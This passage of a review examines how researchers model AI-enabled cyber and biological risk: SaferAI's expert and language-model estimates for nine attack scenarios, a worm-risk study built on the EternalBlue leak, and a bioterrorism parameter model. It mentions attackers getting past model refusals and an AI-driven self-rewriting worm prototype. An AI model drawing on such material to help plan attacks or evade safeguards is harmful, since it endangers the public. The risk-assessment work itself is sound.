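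The experts' estimates were 30–35% for the models of early 2025, and 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks. Only seven of the twenty experts invited answered every question, and the organisers discarded answers from two who had misunderstood what was being asked. The experts worked in two groups, which disagreed. For the fourth task, which had taken the fastest team about four hours, the final estimates were 55%, 60% and 60% in one group, and 33% and 33% in the other.

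The first group reasoned that many gangs have limited technical skill, so a model that solves hard problems would help them a lot. The second group thought that real malware development involves many connected problems, so success on isolated puzzles is weak evidence, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. Because the five participants talked in two groups, their answers are closer to two independent opinions than to five. One member of the first group raised an estimate from 40% to 55% after seeing colleagues' answers of 55% and 60%. Some participants also felt drawn to give a higher number for each new task, because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

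Since then, leading models have come close to the maximum score on Cybench, and GPT-6.2 Astra has taken over AISI's simulated Zero Energy network from start to finish. This makes a low estimate for today's models harder to defend. But the second group was right that the puzzles were a poor guide to this question, since only a different kind of test showed that models could handle connected problems. Murray and colleagues conclude that building more capture-the-flag tasks would not resolve such disagreements. They recommend tests closer to the real attack step, such as uplift studies, which compare people's results with and without AI.

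### Why the hardest solved task stands for the score

A benchmark with forty tasks has about a trillion possible combinations of successes and failures, and no expert could give an estimate for each. If the tasks form a single scale of difficulty, the hardest task a model reliably solves is enough to summarize its results on all of them. Experts can then consider a specific technical problem instead of a score such as 55%.

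Cybench fits this assumption fairly well. In its original tests, most models solved some of the tasks that had taken the fastest team less than 11 minutes, but without guidance no model solved a task that had taken longer. The fastest team's time is still a noisy measure of difficulty, because some tasks take people hours only because they are tedious, and others depend on a small piece of specialised knowledge that a model may happen to have.

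For the nine later models, SaferAI added BountyBench, a set of real flaws that companies had paid people to report. BountyBench has no comparable record of human solving times, so Murray and colleagues had a language model rank its tasks by difficulty in four different ways, combined the four lists, and asked a human expert to check part of the result. To place the best available agent on that scale, they added up the ranks of the five tasks it had solved (3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47), which came to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so they treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and none of the others.

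In fact, it had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder ones, so the experts were estimating what criminals could do with a model quite unlike the real one. This matters most for steps like breaking in, where an attacker needs only one working exploit, and three hard successes may therefore be more useful to a gang than a dozen easy ones.

### The nine attacks

The December report defines each scenario by an attacker, a target and a method. It grades attackers on RAND's five-level scale, which runs from amateurs with up to $1,000 to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The last column of the table shows the change in expected losses from a baseline without AI when attackers had unrestricted use of the best AI of late 2025.

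| Attacker | Target | Method | Expected losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Small and medium firms, regional banks | Phishing, then changing the payment details on a real invoice | Higher (largest rise) |
| One to three criminals | Organisations with valuable data, such as law firms | Bought passwords, data theft and extortion | Higher |
| One to three criminals | Small and medium firms | Phishing for passwords to sell to other gangs | Higher |
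| Gang of about ten | Banks, retailers, telecoms companies | Flooding services with traffic | Higher |
| Gang of about ten | Firms with 75–250 employees | Ransomware, entering through a flaw in internet-facing software | Higher |
| Gang of about ten | Firms with revenue of $250 million to $1 billion | The same | Lower |
| Leading state-level group | Regional electricity distributor | Cutting off power | Higher |
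| Leading state-level group | Electricity company covering several US states | The same, on a larger scale | Higher |
| Top unit of a leading state | Defence and aerospace contractor | Spying with malware that keeps rewriting itself | Lower |

Expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, but this proportion can't be generalised to cybercrime as a whole, because Murray and colleagues kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. They also favoured attacks that have been common in the past and removed unrealistic combinations, such as amateurs attacking power grids.

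All nine estimates assume that attackers can get past any safeguards on the AI. A developer with effective safeguards would have to multiply the added losses by the chance that attackers get full access anyway.

### Building a baseline of $102 million

The report works through the baseline for ransomware attacks on small firms in detail. Many of the gangs behind these attacks are affiliates, which use malware supplied by a larger criminal group in return for a share of the ransom. Murray and colleagues estimated that there are 700 affiliates, of which 200 are gangs of about ten people. They assumed that 40% of these gangs attack small firms, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through software flaws, which leaves about ten gangs.

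Estimating the number of attempts was harder, because records mostly cover successful attacks. The gang's working hours allowed at most about 150 attempts a year. The modellers also estimated 350 from past successes and 400 from the gang's need for one ransom payment a month to stay together, and they settled on 200. An attempt must succeed at nine steps, each with a 50% to 90% chance, which gives an overall chance of 6.4%. The average loss per successful attack is $815,000, of which $650,000 is for recovery and $165,000 is for ransom, averaged over all victims because only about 30% pay. Multiplying the rounded figures gives a loss of $102 million a year.

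The figure of 350 attempts depends on what "affiliate" means. Records suggest that an affiliate has three or four successes a year. The modellers took "affiliate" to mean one person, so they multiplied by ten to cover the whole gang, then divided by an assumed success rate of 10%. But elsewhere in the same model, an affiliate is a whole gang. The baseline is $29 million if each gang has 3.5 successes a year, and $285 million if each member does.

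Their own check supports a figure between the two. The model implies about $600 million in ransom payments worldwide when scaled up to all affiliates, while the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis counted $813 million in 2024. An error in this figure would mostly cancel out in the ratio between losses with and without AI.

### What the experts did

SaferAI asked 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI on this scenario, and nine agreed. They considered ten factors, including the number of gangs, the attempts per gang and the chance of success at each uncertain step. To save effort, the organisers left out steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time, where AI could add little. For each factor at each of five levels of AI ability, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values.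 Each expert therefore gave fifty sets of answers in each of two rounds. Between rounds, they discussed their reasoning in an online workshop led by superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. The exercise took eight weeks and cost about $10,000.

The disagreements were often about things that no hacking benchmark measures. Some experts expected AI to bring in new gangs. Others replied that the main barriers to becoming an affiliate are trust and money, noting that the ransomware group LockBit had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. Some thought automation would allow many more attempts, while others doubted gangs would want the extra attention. The experts also largely disagreed about whether a model that is good at hacking would be any better at negotiating a ransom.

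The experts' answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of gangs, than for probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100% and a quantity has no such limit. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same answer for a factor at every level of AI ability.

Murray and colleagues also compared how far each expert's estimate was from the group's average with how wide a range that expert gave. An expert who knows that most colleagues disagree has a reason to be less certain, so the two should rise together. The correlation averaged 0.38 but ranged from 0.08 to 0.80 between experts, so some hardly widened their ranges when they were far from the average.

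The modellers fitted a probability distribution to each answer and combined them in a Monte Carlo simulation. Each draw picks one expert at random and takes every factor from that expert's distributions. This keeps together the high values that an expert who expects AI to help criminals a great deal may give for several factors. Averaging the experts factor by factor would have mixed optimists with pessimists and made the total look more certain. The simulation still treats each expert's errors as independent across factors, so it captures only part of the correlation.

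### Language models as substitute experts

At eight weeks per scenario, nine scenarios would have taken well over a year if done one after another, so the modellers got their estimates for the other eight from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave it five roles, including a malware analyst and a network defender, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values. A second round of estimates, which is supposed to improve people's answers, made no significant difference to the quality of the model's.

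Human experts and the language model both estimated the ransomware scenario for small firms, so their estimates can be compared directly. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities were often lower than the experts', by up to 70%. These errors multiply, so if the number of gangs, the attempts per gang and the loss per success were all 70% too low, the estimated losses would be too low by a factor of 37. The experts did predict much larger increases in total losses than the language model, in some cases more than ten times as large.

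The true gap may be wider still for the AI of late 2025. The experts had considered only half as many tasks as the language model, so the modellers had to round the AI's ability down to the nearest task the experts had seen. For the factors linked to Cybench, the experts were therefore judging a weaker AI, with its ability set at an 11-minute task instead of the 43-minute task used for the language model.

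Agreement with nine people does not show that the language model is accurate, since the people may be wrong too. Its answers were also sometimes inconsistent. Its most likely value for the chance that a victim pays was 34% with the AI of late 2025 but 30% with an AI that could solve every benchmark task, even though a more capable AI should not make extortion less successful. The human experts' estimates of total losses always rose with the AI's ability, although this may be partly because they saw all the tasks at once.

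The five roles' estimates also varied less than the experts' did. Because one language model played all five roles, the estimates probably share many of the same mistakes, so the narrower spread is weak evidence of greater certainty.

### Two scenarios in which AI seemed to lower the risk

Expected losses fell in two scenarios, ransomware against large firms and espionage by a top state unit. In the language model's explanation, the AI of 2025 would hinder or mislead skilled attackers. This is possible, but a skilled attacker could stop using a tool that doesn't help.

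A more likely explanation for much of the fall is that the language model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline's, which can lower the mean. For quantities, Murray and colleagues used the PERT distribution, which has a lowest value a, a most likely value m, a highest value b, and a mean of

(a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose the baseline number of gangs is between 1 and 60, with 10 the most likely value, which gives a mean of 16.8. If the language model then gives a most likely value of 11 with AI, but a range of only 5 to 20, the mean is 11.5. The mean has fallen by almost a third even though the most likely value has risen by 10%. Small falls in several factors multiply into a large fall in the total.

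The same problem could have hidden part of the increase in the other seven scenarios. A simple remedy would be to ask experts for the ratio of each factor's value with AI to its value without AI, and apply that ratio to the baseline distribution. The estimates with and without AI would then share the same baseline uncertainty.

### How large and how certain the increases are

For ransomware against small firms, the language model's estimates give a 90% range of $8.8 million to $1.75 billion a year with the AI of late 2025. With an AI that solves every task in both benchmarks, a case that recent Cybench scores have made less hypothetical, the range is $30 million to $2.9 billion. The most likely value roughly doubles, from $103 million to $196 million, but the two ranges overlap almost completely.

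The range spans a factor of about 200, so a much coarser method might estimate the total nearly as well. Murray and colleagues describe one, proposed by Wisakanto and colleagues, that sorts likelihood and severity into bands spanning orders of magnitude. It would be less useful for comparing attack steps, which is the main purpose of SaferAI's models.

To find out which factors drive the increase, the modellers used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. In a model that only multiplies factors together, each factor's share of the increase depends on the logarithm of its growth. For example, if AI doubles the number of attackers and multiplies their chance of success by 1.5, losses triple. The growth in attackers accounts for ln 2 / ln 3, or 63%, of the increase, and the higher chance of success accounts for the other 37%.

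No single factor was the main driver across the nine scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The second finding is somewhat doubtful, because eight of the nine scenarios had no human estimates and the language model tends to give low estimates for some quantities, including the number of attempts. The number of attempts is also the factor that should respond most directly to cheaper attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind, working from attack costs, had concluded that AI was mainly helping criminals work faster and at larger scale.

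The report includes two pairs of scenarios that differ only in target size, to test whether AI leads attackers to take on bigger victims. For ransomware, there was no clear sign of this, since the number of gangs attacking small firms grew and the number attacking large firms hardly changed. For electricity companies, the number of attackers grew faster for large targets than for small ones, but successful attacks grew more slowly. Murray and colleagues advise against using any of these figures for decisions without further validation.

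### Where attacks fail

The models can also show which steps stop the most attacks. SaferAI measures this with normalised surprisal, which is a step's share of the total improbability of a successful attack:

step's share = ln(chance of success at the step) / sum of the same logarithm over all steps

A step that always succeeds has a share of zero. The table applies the formula to the best guesses in the baseline for ransomware against small firms. It leaves out the victim's decision to pay, which the model includes in the loss.

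| Step | Chance of success | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 25% |
| Getting in | 60% | 19% |
| Moving to other machines | 65% | 16% |
| Gaining wider permissions | 70% | 13% |
| Encrypting data and disabling backups | 80% | 8% |
| The other four steps together | 85–90% each | 19% |

SaferAI's own ranking uses the full distributions from the human experts. In that ranking, gaining wider permissions is a bigger obstacle than moving to other machines when attackers have no AI, but the order reverses with the AI of late 2025. SaferAI presents this as an example of how bottlenecks shift as AI improves, and suggests that defenders could use such results to plan their spending. But in the table, which uses best guesses, moving to other machines is already the bigger obstacle without AI. The baseline range for gaining permissions is very wide, from 25% to 90%,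 which probably pulls its average below the best guess of 70%. Because the reversal depends on whether the analyst uses averages or best guesses, it is not a good reason for a company to move its security budget from one step to the other.

The change at higher levels of AI ability looks better supported because the experts gave a clear reason for it. If AI can solve the hardest BountyBench tasks, getting into a network becomes less of an obstacle than the steps that follow. Those tasks involve exploiting flaws much like the ones that let an attacker in, and some experts thought the chance of getting in could approach 100%. Moving around inside depends more on how the victim has divided up its network, which a better exploit may not change.

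Estimated losses also responded much more strongly to BountyBench scores than to Cybench scores. SaferAI attributes this to BountyBench tasks being harder and more realistic, which makes success on them better evidence about real attacks. That is plausible, but the modellers' decision to link each factor to only one benchmark also contributes. The number of gangs, the attempts per gang and the early steps of the attack depended on BountyBench, while the later steps and the losses depended on Cybench. The numbers of gangs and attempts have no upper limit, so increasing them can raise the total much more than improving a step that already succeeds 80% of the time.

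Some of the links to Cybench are also weak. Cybench is used to estimate the chance that a victim pays, because its cryptography puzzles may reflect how well a gang could encrypt files. The modellers acknowledge that neither benchmark is a good fit for ransom negotiations. An expert who sees no connection between the puzzles and a negotiation will give much the same estimate however many puzzles the AI can solve, so a higher score will seem to have little effect on losses.

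### Asking for the total instead

A simpler method would be to show specialists a new AI model and everything known about it, and ask how much damage it will cause in a year. Supporters think this would be more accurate than multiplying answers to dozens of narrow questions. The specialists could draw on more than two benchmark scores and allow for reactions that a fixed risk model leaves out. Attacks may multiply once they become profitable, as in the break-even model. Defenders may spend more as losses rise, the easiest victims may run out, or governments may step in. Software makers may use the same AI to find and fix their flaws first. Any of these could change the total damage more than a better estimate of one attack step would.

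SaferAI's researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier to answer. They cite studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which people estimated the parts of a problem better than the whole, but accept that these studies may not apply to cybercrime. A single total also doesn't show where the risk comes from, so it helps little in deciding which step to defend or which test to build. Two experts who give different totals may be imagining different attackers without anyone knowing. Even when asked about a single step, experts in the pilot wanted to know how strong the victim's defences were and how much time the gang had.

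Supporters of direct estimates can partly answer this by pointing out that if experts agree on every narrow question but disagree on the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together. A decomposed model doesn't settle that disagreement, because the organisers have already chosen the structure, and the agreement it produces can be misleading.

The criticism of fixed models is partly right. SaferAI's experts did estimate how better AI would change the number of gangs and the number of attempts, so they could allow for higher profits if they thought of them. But they answered each question separately, so an expert who expected AI to double the chance of success could not make the number of attempts in the model rise as a result. SaferAI could add such links, but the experts would have to estimate each one, and a bad estimate could do more harm than leaving the link out. Its researchers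 agree that the fixed structure is probably the method's biggest weakness. They also don't know whether the accuracy gained by asking narrow questions is lost when the answers are multiplied together.

The direct question seems better for forecasting total losses when the experts know the model well and have thought about how both sides will respond. It can't replace the decomposed model for deciding what to defend or test. The two methods are also more useful together, and SaferAI wants to use direct estimates to calibrate its models once it has the money and the experts' time. Suppose the experts' narrow answers imply that losses will triple, but their direct estimate is that losses will rise by half. They may expect defenders' reactions to prevent half of the damage, or they may doubt one of their own narrow answers, and the organisers can ask them which it is.

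Only a comparison with real outcomes could show which method is more accurate. For example, both groups of experts could forecast how many ransomware victims gangs will name on their websites in the following year. SaferAI has not yet tested its models against incident data.

### Updating the estimates with new evidence

SaferAI represents each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which every uncertain quantity is a node and arrows show which quantities depend on which. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using such networks to set limits on acceptable risk. The main advantage of these networks is that analysts can enter new evidence of different kinds and recalculate every probability that depends on it.

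Suppose analysts think there is a 50% chance that a new model can take over well-defended networks. A model with this ability would pass a cyber range test 90% of the time, and a model without it 10% of the time. If the model passes, the probability that it has the ability rises to 90%. Suppose also that the chance of a month without a major incident is 40% if the model has the ability and 80% if it doesn't. After one such month, the probability falls to 82%. A rule based only on test scores would not account for the quiet month.

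SaferAI's networks don't yet do this. The user enters the benchmark results, and the simulation works forwards to the losses. To limit the number of questions, the modellers made each step depend only on the step before it and on one benchmark. Murray and colleagues say the resulting network can estimate the chance of a complete attack but not, for example, how success at one step changes the chances at a much later one. A report that a gang had succeeded at a particular step could not improve the network's estimates much.

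The number of questions for the experts grows quickly as each factor in the network depends on more things. If a factor depended on both benchmarks, with five levels of ability on each, the experts would have to consider 25 combinations instead of five. A node that depends on ten yes-or-no conditions can need 1,024 probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) lists this growth and the computing needed to update a large network as the two obstacles to using Bayesian networks on a larger scale.

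SaferAI has been working on adding other evidence to its models, including cyber range results, records of AI agents' actions during tests, and incident reports. It is also applying the method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cyber ranges should help most with the steps inside a network, where the benchmark tasks available to experts were least relevant. They would do little to improve estimates of the number of gangs or the size of the losses, which the experts disagreed on most.

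## Estimating the risk of computer worms

SaferAI's researchers started from benchmark scores and asked what each score would mean for nine kinds of attack. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) instead start from one kind of harm, ask which missing ability keeps most attackers from causing it, and estimate how much the harm would grow if AI supplied that ability. Both did the work at GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI governance.

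A worm is malicious software that copies itself from one computer to the next, so the attacker doesn't have to break into each one separately. Halstead and Righetti chose to focus on worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on a very large number of computers, partly because one narrow ability seemed to be holding attackers back, whereas espionage and attacks on power grids need many different abilities.

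### The leak of 2017

WannaCry, which North Korean hackers released in May 2017, infected about 230,000 computers in seven hours, encrypting files and demanding a ransom. Its spread then slowed sharply because a researcher registered a web address that the worm checked before encrypting anything, which turned out to work as an off switch. Russia released NotPetya the following month. It entered companies through Ukrainian accounting software, spread through their internal networks and encrypted data with no way to recover it. Halstead and Righetti estimate the damage at roughly $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya.

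The WannaCry and NotPetya worms both used EternalBlue, an exploit that analysts at the US National Security Agency had reportedly spent nearly a year developing. It worked on about 400 million Windows computers, needed no click from the victim and gave the attacker full control. A group called the Shadow Brokers stole the exploit and published it on 14 April 2017, a month after Microsoft had released a fix. WannaCry appeared 28 days after the leak, and NotPetya appeared 74 days after.

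Halstead and Righetti call an exploit "elite" if it needs no user action, lets the attacker run any code remotely, gives administrator rights or higher, and works against more than ten million systems.

The leak was a natural experiment, meaning an event that changes one factor while leaving most others alone. Attackers' motives and their skill at writing the rest of a worm were probably much the same in May 2017 as in March, but elite exploits had become freely available. WannaCry and NotPetya are the only worms after 2009 in a dataset of major worms that runs to 2023. A lack of willing attackers doesn't explain the gap between 2009 and 2017, because individual hackers had released many worms before 2005, when email filters were weak and few people installed updates.

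The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the leak. Russian hackers began work on NotPetya in December 2016 and may have had the stolen exploits by February, before the public did. NotPetya could also reach patched computers by using passwords it found on infected ones, so the exploits can't account for all of its damage. And Russia may already have had elite exploits of its own but preferred to save them for spying. In that case, the leak supplied exploits that Russia could use without giving up its own, though AI could also supply such exploits.

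The bigger difficulty is that states built both worms. Tens of thousands of individual hackers had free access to EternalBlue, and none is known to have released anything as destructive before most computers had the fix. Even WannaCry's state-backed programmers made several serious errors. The leak is therefore good evidence that exploits were the bottleneck for states, but weaker evidence that they were the bottleneck for lone hackers, who may also struggle to build the rest of the worm.

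Market prices suggest that few individuals can write an elite exploit. Brokers offer $1–7 million for one, a price that would collapse if thousands of individuals could write them. Halstead and Righetti also used Claude Opus 4.8 to search a Google list of zero-days that attackers had used since 2020. It identified nine that were plausibly elite, including five from 2025. Lone attackers had developed none of the nine. Nobody else has checked that classification.

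### A threshold about people

Halstead and Righetti condition their estimate on a hypothetical study at the end of 2025, which finds that access to the best AI models enables 25% of moderately skilled hackers working alone to find vulnerabilities and write elite exploits, given three months of full-time work. "Moderately skilled" means broadly capable in information security, with a budget of up to $10,000 for an operation.

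This threshold counts people who succeed with a model's help, so it includes much that a count of solved benchmark tasks leaves out, such as finding the flaw, noticing when the model is wrong and persisting after failures. GPT-6 Astra's 100% on ExploitBench is little evidence of any of this, because the testers gave the model the patch for each flaw. SaferAI's experts had to guess how a model's ability to solve a Cybench puzzle would affect a criminal's chance of success. A study with human participants would measure much of that effect directly.

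The study would also be slow and expensive. Forty participants working for three months would put in ten person-years. If ten of them succeeded, the approximate 95% interval for the success rate would run from 12% to 38%. Developers might have released a stronger model by the time the study ended. The organisers would also have to keep ten or more dangerous exploits secret until the software makers had fixed the flaws.

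### Who could release a worm, and who would

The risk model divides attackers into five groups, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each group i, the chance of an attack in a given year is

pᵢ = capabilityᵢ × willingnessᵢ

where capability is the chance that the group can build a worm, and willingness is the chance that at least one member would release it if able. The expected damage from the first major worm of the year is then

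(1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₅)) × damage

Subtracting the damage estimated without further AI progress gives the added damage. The model covers only the first worm because that attack could change the chance of later ones by prompting better security or inspiring imitators.

Halstead and Righetti supplied their own inputs and ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. Twenty-one people answered in July and August 2025, and 17 answered a second round that winter. Thirteen in each round were superforecasters, and the rest were experts in cybersecurity or AI's effects on it. The table gives the second round's median answers for the case without further AI progress. Each cell shows willingness, then capability. Capability is the chance of developing an elite exploit multiplied by the chance of completing the rest of the worm.

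| Attacker | Halstead and Righetti | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 99%, about 0% | 90%, about 0% | 99%, about 0% |
| Professional working alone | 85%, under 0.1% | 85%, about 0% | 99%, under 0.1% |
| Team of 10 experienced hackers | 4%, 2% | 60%, under 0.1% | 90%, 13% |
| Team of 100 state-level hackers | 4%, 33% | 57%, 15% | 18%, 67% |
| Team of 1,000 state-level hackers | 3%, 95% | 35%, 92% | 5%, 94% |
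| **Chance of a worm in a year** | **4%** | **38%** | **26%** |

The bottom row applies the formula to the medians, which is cruder than Halstead and Righetti's simulation but shows how much the disagreements matter. The experts all think that lone hackers would be willing to release a worm but unable to build one. They disagree most about whether criminal teams and states would release a worm, and whether the middle groups could build one. Some experts gave a team of 100 state-level hackers a 1–5% chance of developing an elite exploit, while several others put it above 50%.

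The experts' estimate of a 38% yearly chance of a worm causing at least $1 billion in damage is probably too high. At that rate, there should have been about six such worms between 2009 and 2025. There were two, which implies a yearly chance of about 13%, though this is only a rough check. The estimate also comes from a convenience sample of only four experts. Even if they had been a random sample of all experts, the range from their lowest answer to their highest would have had only an 87.5% chance of containing the median expert's view. Some of the survey's experts had also commented on drafts of the report.

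The agreement in the table is also weaker evidence than it seems. Respondents had read a 16-page version of the report before answering, so their view that exploits are the bottleneck is not independent of the report. Halstead and Righetti then moved several of their own capability estimates towards the survey's answers where the evidence was ambiguous. The disagreements about willingness are more informative because no one adjusted the estimates to remove them.

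### What a worm costs

Halstead and Righetti estimated the damage themselves. Their NotPetya figure relies mainly on an academic study that found $1.8 billion in losses at eight companies and $7.3 billion among those companies' customers. The total may be too high because some of the lost sales went to competitors, or too low because it leaves out Ukraine, where about three-quarters of the infections occurred. Adjusting for Ukraine raises the total to about $17 billion. An alternative calculation, based on a Ukrainian minister's estimate of the national loss, gives $2.6 billion.

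The WannaCry figure is less certain. Halstead and Righetti estimate $1–4 billion, basing the lower end on costs to English hospitals. Published estimates of the worm's cost to England's health service range from £5.9 million to £92 million. If the world economy lost as large a share of its output as the health service lost of its budget, global damage would be between $4.4 billion and $68 billion.

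A future worm without WannaCry's off switch could do more harm. WannaCry infections were doubling about every 1.2 hours, and ten more hours at that rate would have meant 78 million infected computers and $674 billion in damage. Halstead and Righetti reject that extrapolation because defenders would disconnect machines and the worm would run out of new targets. A company that has already shut down also loses little more when the rest of its computers are infected. Halstead and Righetti give more weight to scenarios from the insurance market Lloyd's, in which a global ransomware worm costs $85–193 billion, and take about $150 billion as a rough upper bound.

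They are less consistent about the lower bound, which is $10 billion in their discussion of damage but $1 billion where they feed the respondents' answers into the model. If the bounds mark a 90% range on a lognormal distribution, using $1 billion instead of $10 billion lowers the median damage from $39 billion to $12 billion and lowers every result with it. A minimum of $10 billion would also exclude a repeat of WannaCry.

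### The estimated increase

With these inputs, the risk model implies that reaching the threshold would add roughly $1–10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. For each set of estimates, the upper end of the 90% range is between 10 and 100 times the lower end.

The first round of the survey also asked for the overall risk directly, an approach with its own strengths and weaknesses (see "Filling the gaps with expert judgement: nine cyber risk models"). These are the median answers for 2026:

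| Question | Experts, without and with the AI ability | Superforecasters, without and with it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage | about 12%, then 41% | about 5%, then 15% |
| Expected damage from all data-destroying worms | $15 billion, then $67 billion | $10 billion, then $33 billion |

The increases are three- to fivefold. In dollars, the direct answers show increases of $52 billion and $23 billion, far more than the risk model. Part of the gap arises because the direct question covers every worm in the year, not only the first. Halstead and Righetti also find the baselines of $10–15 billion implausible, since damage from past worms averaged closer to $1 billion a year.

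Very unlikely disasters probably explain much of the excess. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, which adds $1–10 billion to the expected total. Few people can tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% chance, so the dollar totals are less reliable than the ratios.

### How many hackers it takes

Halstead and Righetti assume that everyone in a group has the same ability, so either the whole group can build a worm or nobody in it can. This assumption fits a handful of similar states better than the 10,000 to 100,000 lone professionals that respondents think exist. Under the threshold itself, only a quarter of those professionals can write elite exploits.

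Suppose that 8% of the successful quarter could also build the rest of a worm, as Halstead and Righetti estimate for lone professionals without further AI progress. Then 2% of the whole group could build a complete worm. On the all-or-nothing assumption, multiplying this 2% capability by the 85% willingness gives a 1.7% chance of an attack each year. But if ability varies from person to person, and one professional in a thousand is willing (an invented figure), there are 10 to 100 willing people, each with a 2% chance of being able. The chance that at least one of them is able is between 18% and 87%.

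Halstead and Righetti acknowledge in a footnote that a separate input for the number of attackers might have been better. Leaving it out affects the threshold as well as the total. If AI enabled only 1% of lone professionals to write elite exploits, the same calculation with 100 willing people would still give an 8% yearly chance of an attack, twice Halstead and Righetti's baseline for all groups combined. A study with forty participants would probably miss a true rate of 1%, because it would have a 67% chance of recording no successes, so a developer who waits for a result of 25% may be waiting too long.

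If AI can write elite exploits, it can probably also help build the rest of the worm, which would raise the 8% figure. The figure would be lower if defenses have improved enough since WannaCry. Modern security software can detect a computer that suddenly starts scanning its network, so a worm that simple might not spread far today.

### Safeguards, head starts and open weights

All of these estimates assume that the model is open-weight and has no safeguards. The survey also covered two alternatives. In the first, developers keep the model on their own servers, train it to refuse requests for exploits, and fix weaknesses that let users get around its refusals. In the second, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three groups of vetted bug hunters get unrestricted access to the model for four months, after which anyone can download it.

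The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought either policy would reduce the chance of a $10 billion worm compared with immediate open release. Respondents disagreed widely about how much, and some expected little effect. They thought refusals would mainly stop less skilled attackers, while capable groups could get past them or steal the model. Several doubted that four months was long enough to find and fix so many flaws, and some argued the eventual release would cancel much of the benefit.

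For the first alternative, survey respondents had to assume that no open-weight model was meaningfully better than Meta's Llama 3.1 from July 2024. GLM 5.3, the open-weight model that attacked Firefox in Epoch AI's experiment, is far more capable. An attacker can now switch to another capable model if one company's model refuses to help, so safeguards on proprietary models probably delay attacks for less time than the respondents supposed.

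GLM 5.3's exploits did not count as elite because the victim had to open a web page. Claude Mythos Preview came closer. Its exploit for the FreeBSD operating system met every condition except reach, because too few computers run FreeBSD. Halstead and Righetti concluded in 2026 that nobody had met their threshold, since no model of Mythos's standard was public without safeguards, but that an unrestricted open-weight model of that standard might meet it. The survey's median forecasts had been that the threshold would be met around 2030.

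The threshold also covers only one route to a destructive worm. An attacker might instead combine several weaker exploits, or use a worm that rewrites its own attacks as it spreads. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a working prototype of such a worm. Scientific American reports that the prototype's creators kept it in an isolated virtual environment.

The estimate could be too high because the risk model doesn't account for software makers using the same AI to find and fix flaws. Halstead and Righetti expect attackers to benefit more at first, for between two weeks and three months after an AI model is released, because AI speeds up the writing of exploits and patches more than the installation of patches. After 6 to 12 months, new software that its makers have already checked with AI should start to replace the old. If the extra danger lasted only three months,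 it would add about a quarter of the risk model's figure to that year's expected damage. The full figure would be more accurate if each new AI model started another such period before the last one ended.

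## Estimating the risk of biological misuse

Halstead and Righetti could count vulnerable computers and study two destructive worms, but there is no comparable data for biological weapons. Scanning for exposed targets would not help because almost everyone could catch a new disease, and no catalogue lists the weaknesses that attackers have used. There is also almost no record of past harm. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) cites a count of nine deaths from bioterrorism between 1970 and 2019, and no terrorist is known to have caused an epidemic.

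The potential harm comes mostly from rare, very large epidemics. Righetti compares several estimates of an epidemic's average death toll. Most are between 1 million and 4.5 million, but they fall to 0.4–1.1 million if epidemics that kill more than 100 million people are excluded.

The analyst has to estimate how many people could make and release a dangerous virus, and the far smaller number who would want to. AI could change both numbers, but tests of its ability in biology provide evidence only about the first.

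### Six parameters

Righetti's model covers attacks by one to five people who aren't working for a state or a terrorist organisation. It defines an epidemic as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. States, larger groups and weapons that don't spread from person to person are outside the model, so the total biological risk would be higher. For each group of people,

expected deaths a year = people × share able × share not stopped × share who try × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

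"Able" means that the person can make a known virus in a working laboratory. "Not stopped" means that the person also gets the materials, avoids the police and releases the virus.

The main scenario assumes two future findings. First, a randomised trial shows that AI adds ten percentage points to the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza within three months. Second, AI helps graduates write attack plans that security experts rate 7 out of 9. In an earlier study, teams using only the internet scored 3.5. The table gives Righetti's central values, with arrows where AI changes them. The last row multiplies the four rows above it.

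| | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| Share not stopped | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| People per million who try each year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| **Chance of a release in a year** | **0.6% → 1.2%** | **0.2% → 3.4%** | **0.03% → 1%** |

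A release has a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, and an epidemic kills an average of 2.5 million people. Both figures are the same with and without AI.

The evidence behind these values varies in quality. The numbers of people come from American degree and wealth statistics, scaled up to the world, and the death toll comes mainly from natural epidemics. Righetti estimated the share not stopped by looking at past terrorist plots, attempts to assassinate US presidents and major heists. The 20% chance of an epidemic relies heavily on private conversations with experts. Righetti withholds some of the reasoning because it could help an attacker, so most readers can't check it.

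The share of attackers able to succeed depends partly on how long they persist. Righetti assumes that, of those who put in a month's work, about a third continue for three months and 8% for a year. Forecasts from a separate survey imply that 85% of the graduates who would succeed without AI would need at least six months. To make a large difference, AI would have to help people succeed within the first three to six months, before most of them give up.

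### The estimated rise and its causes

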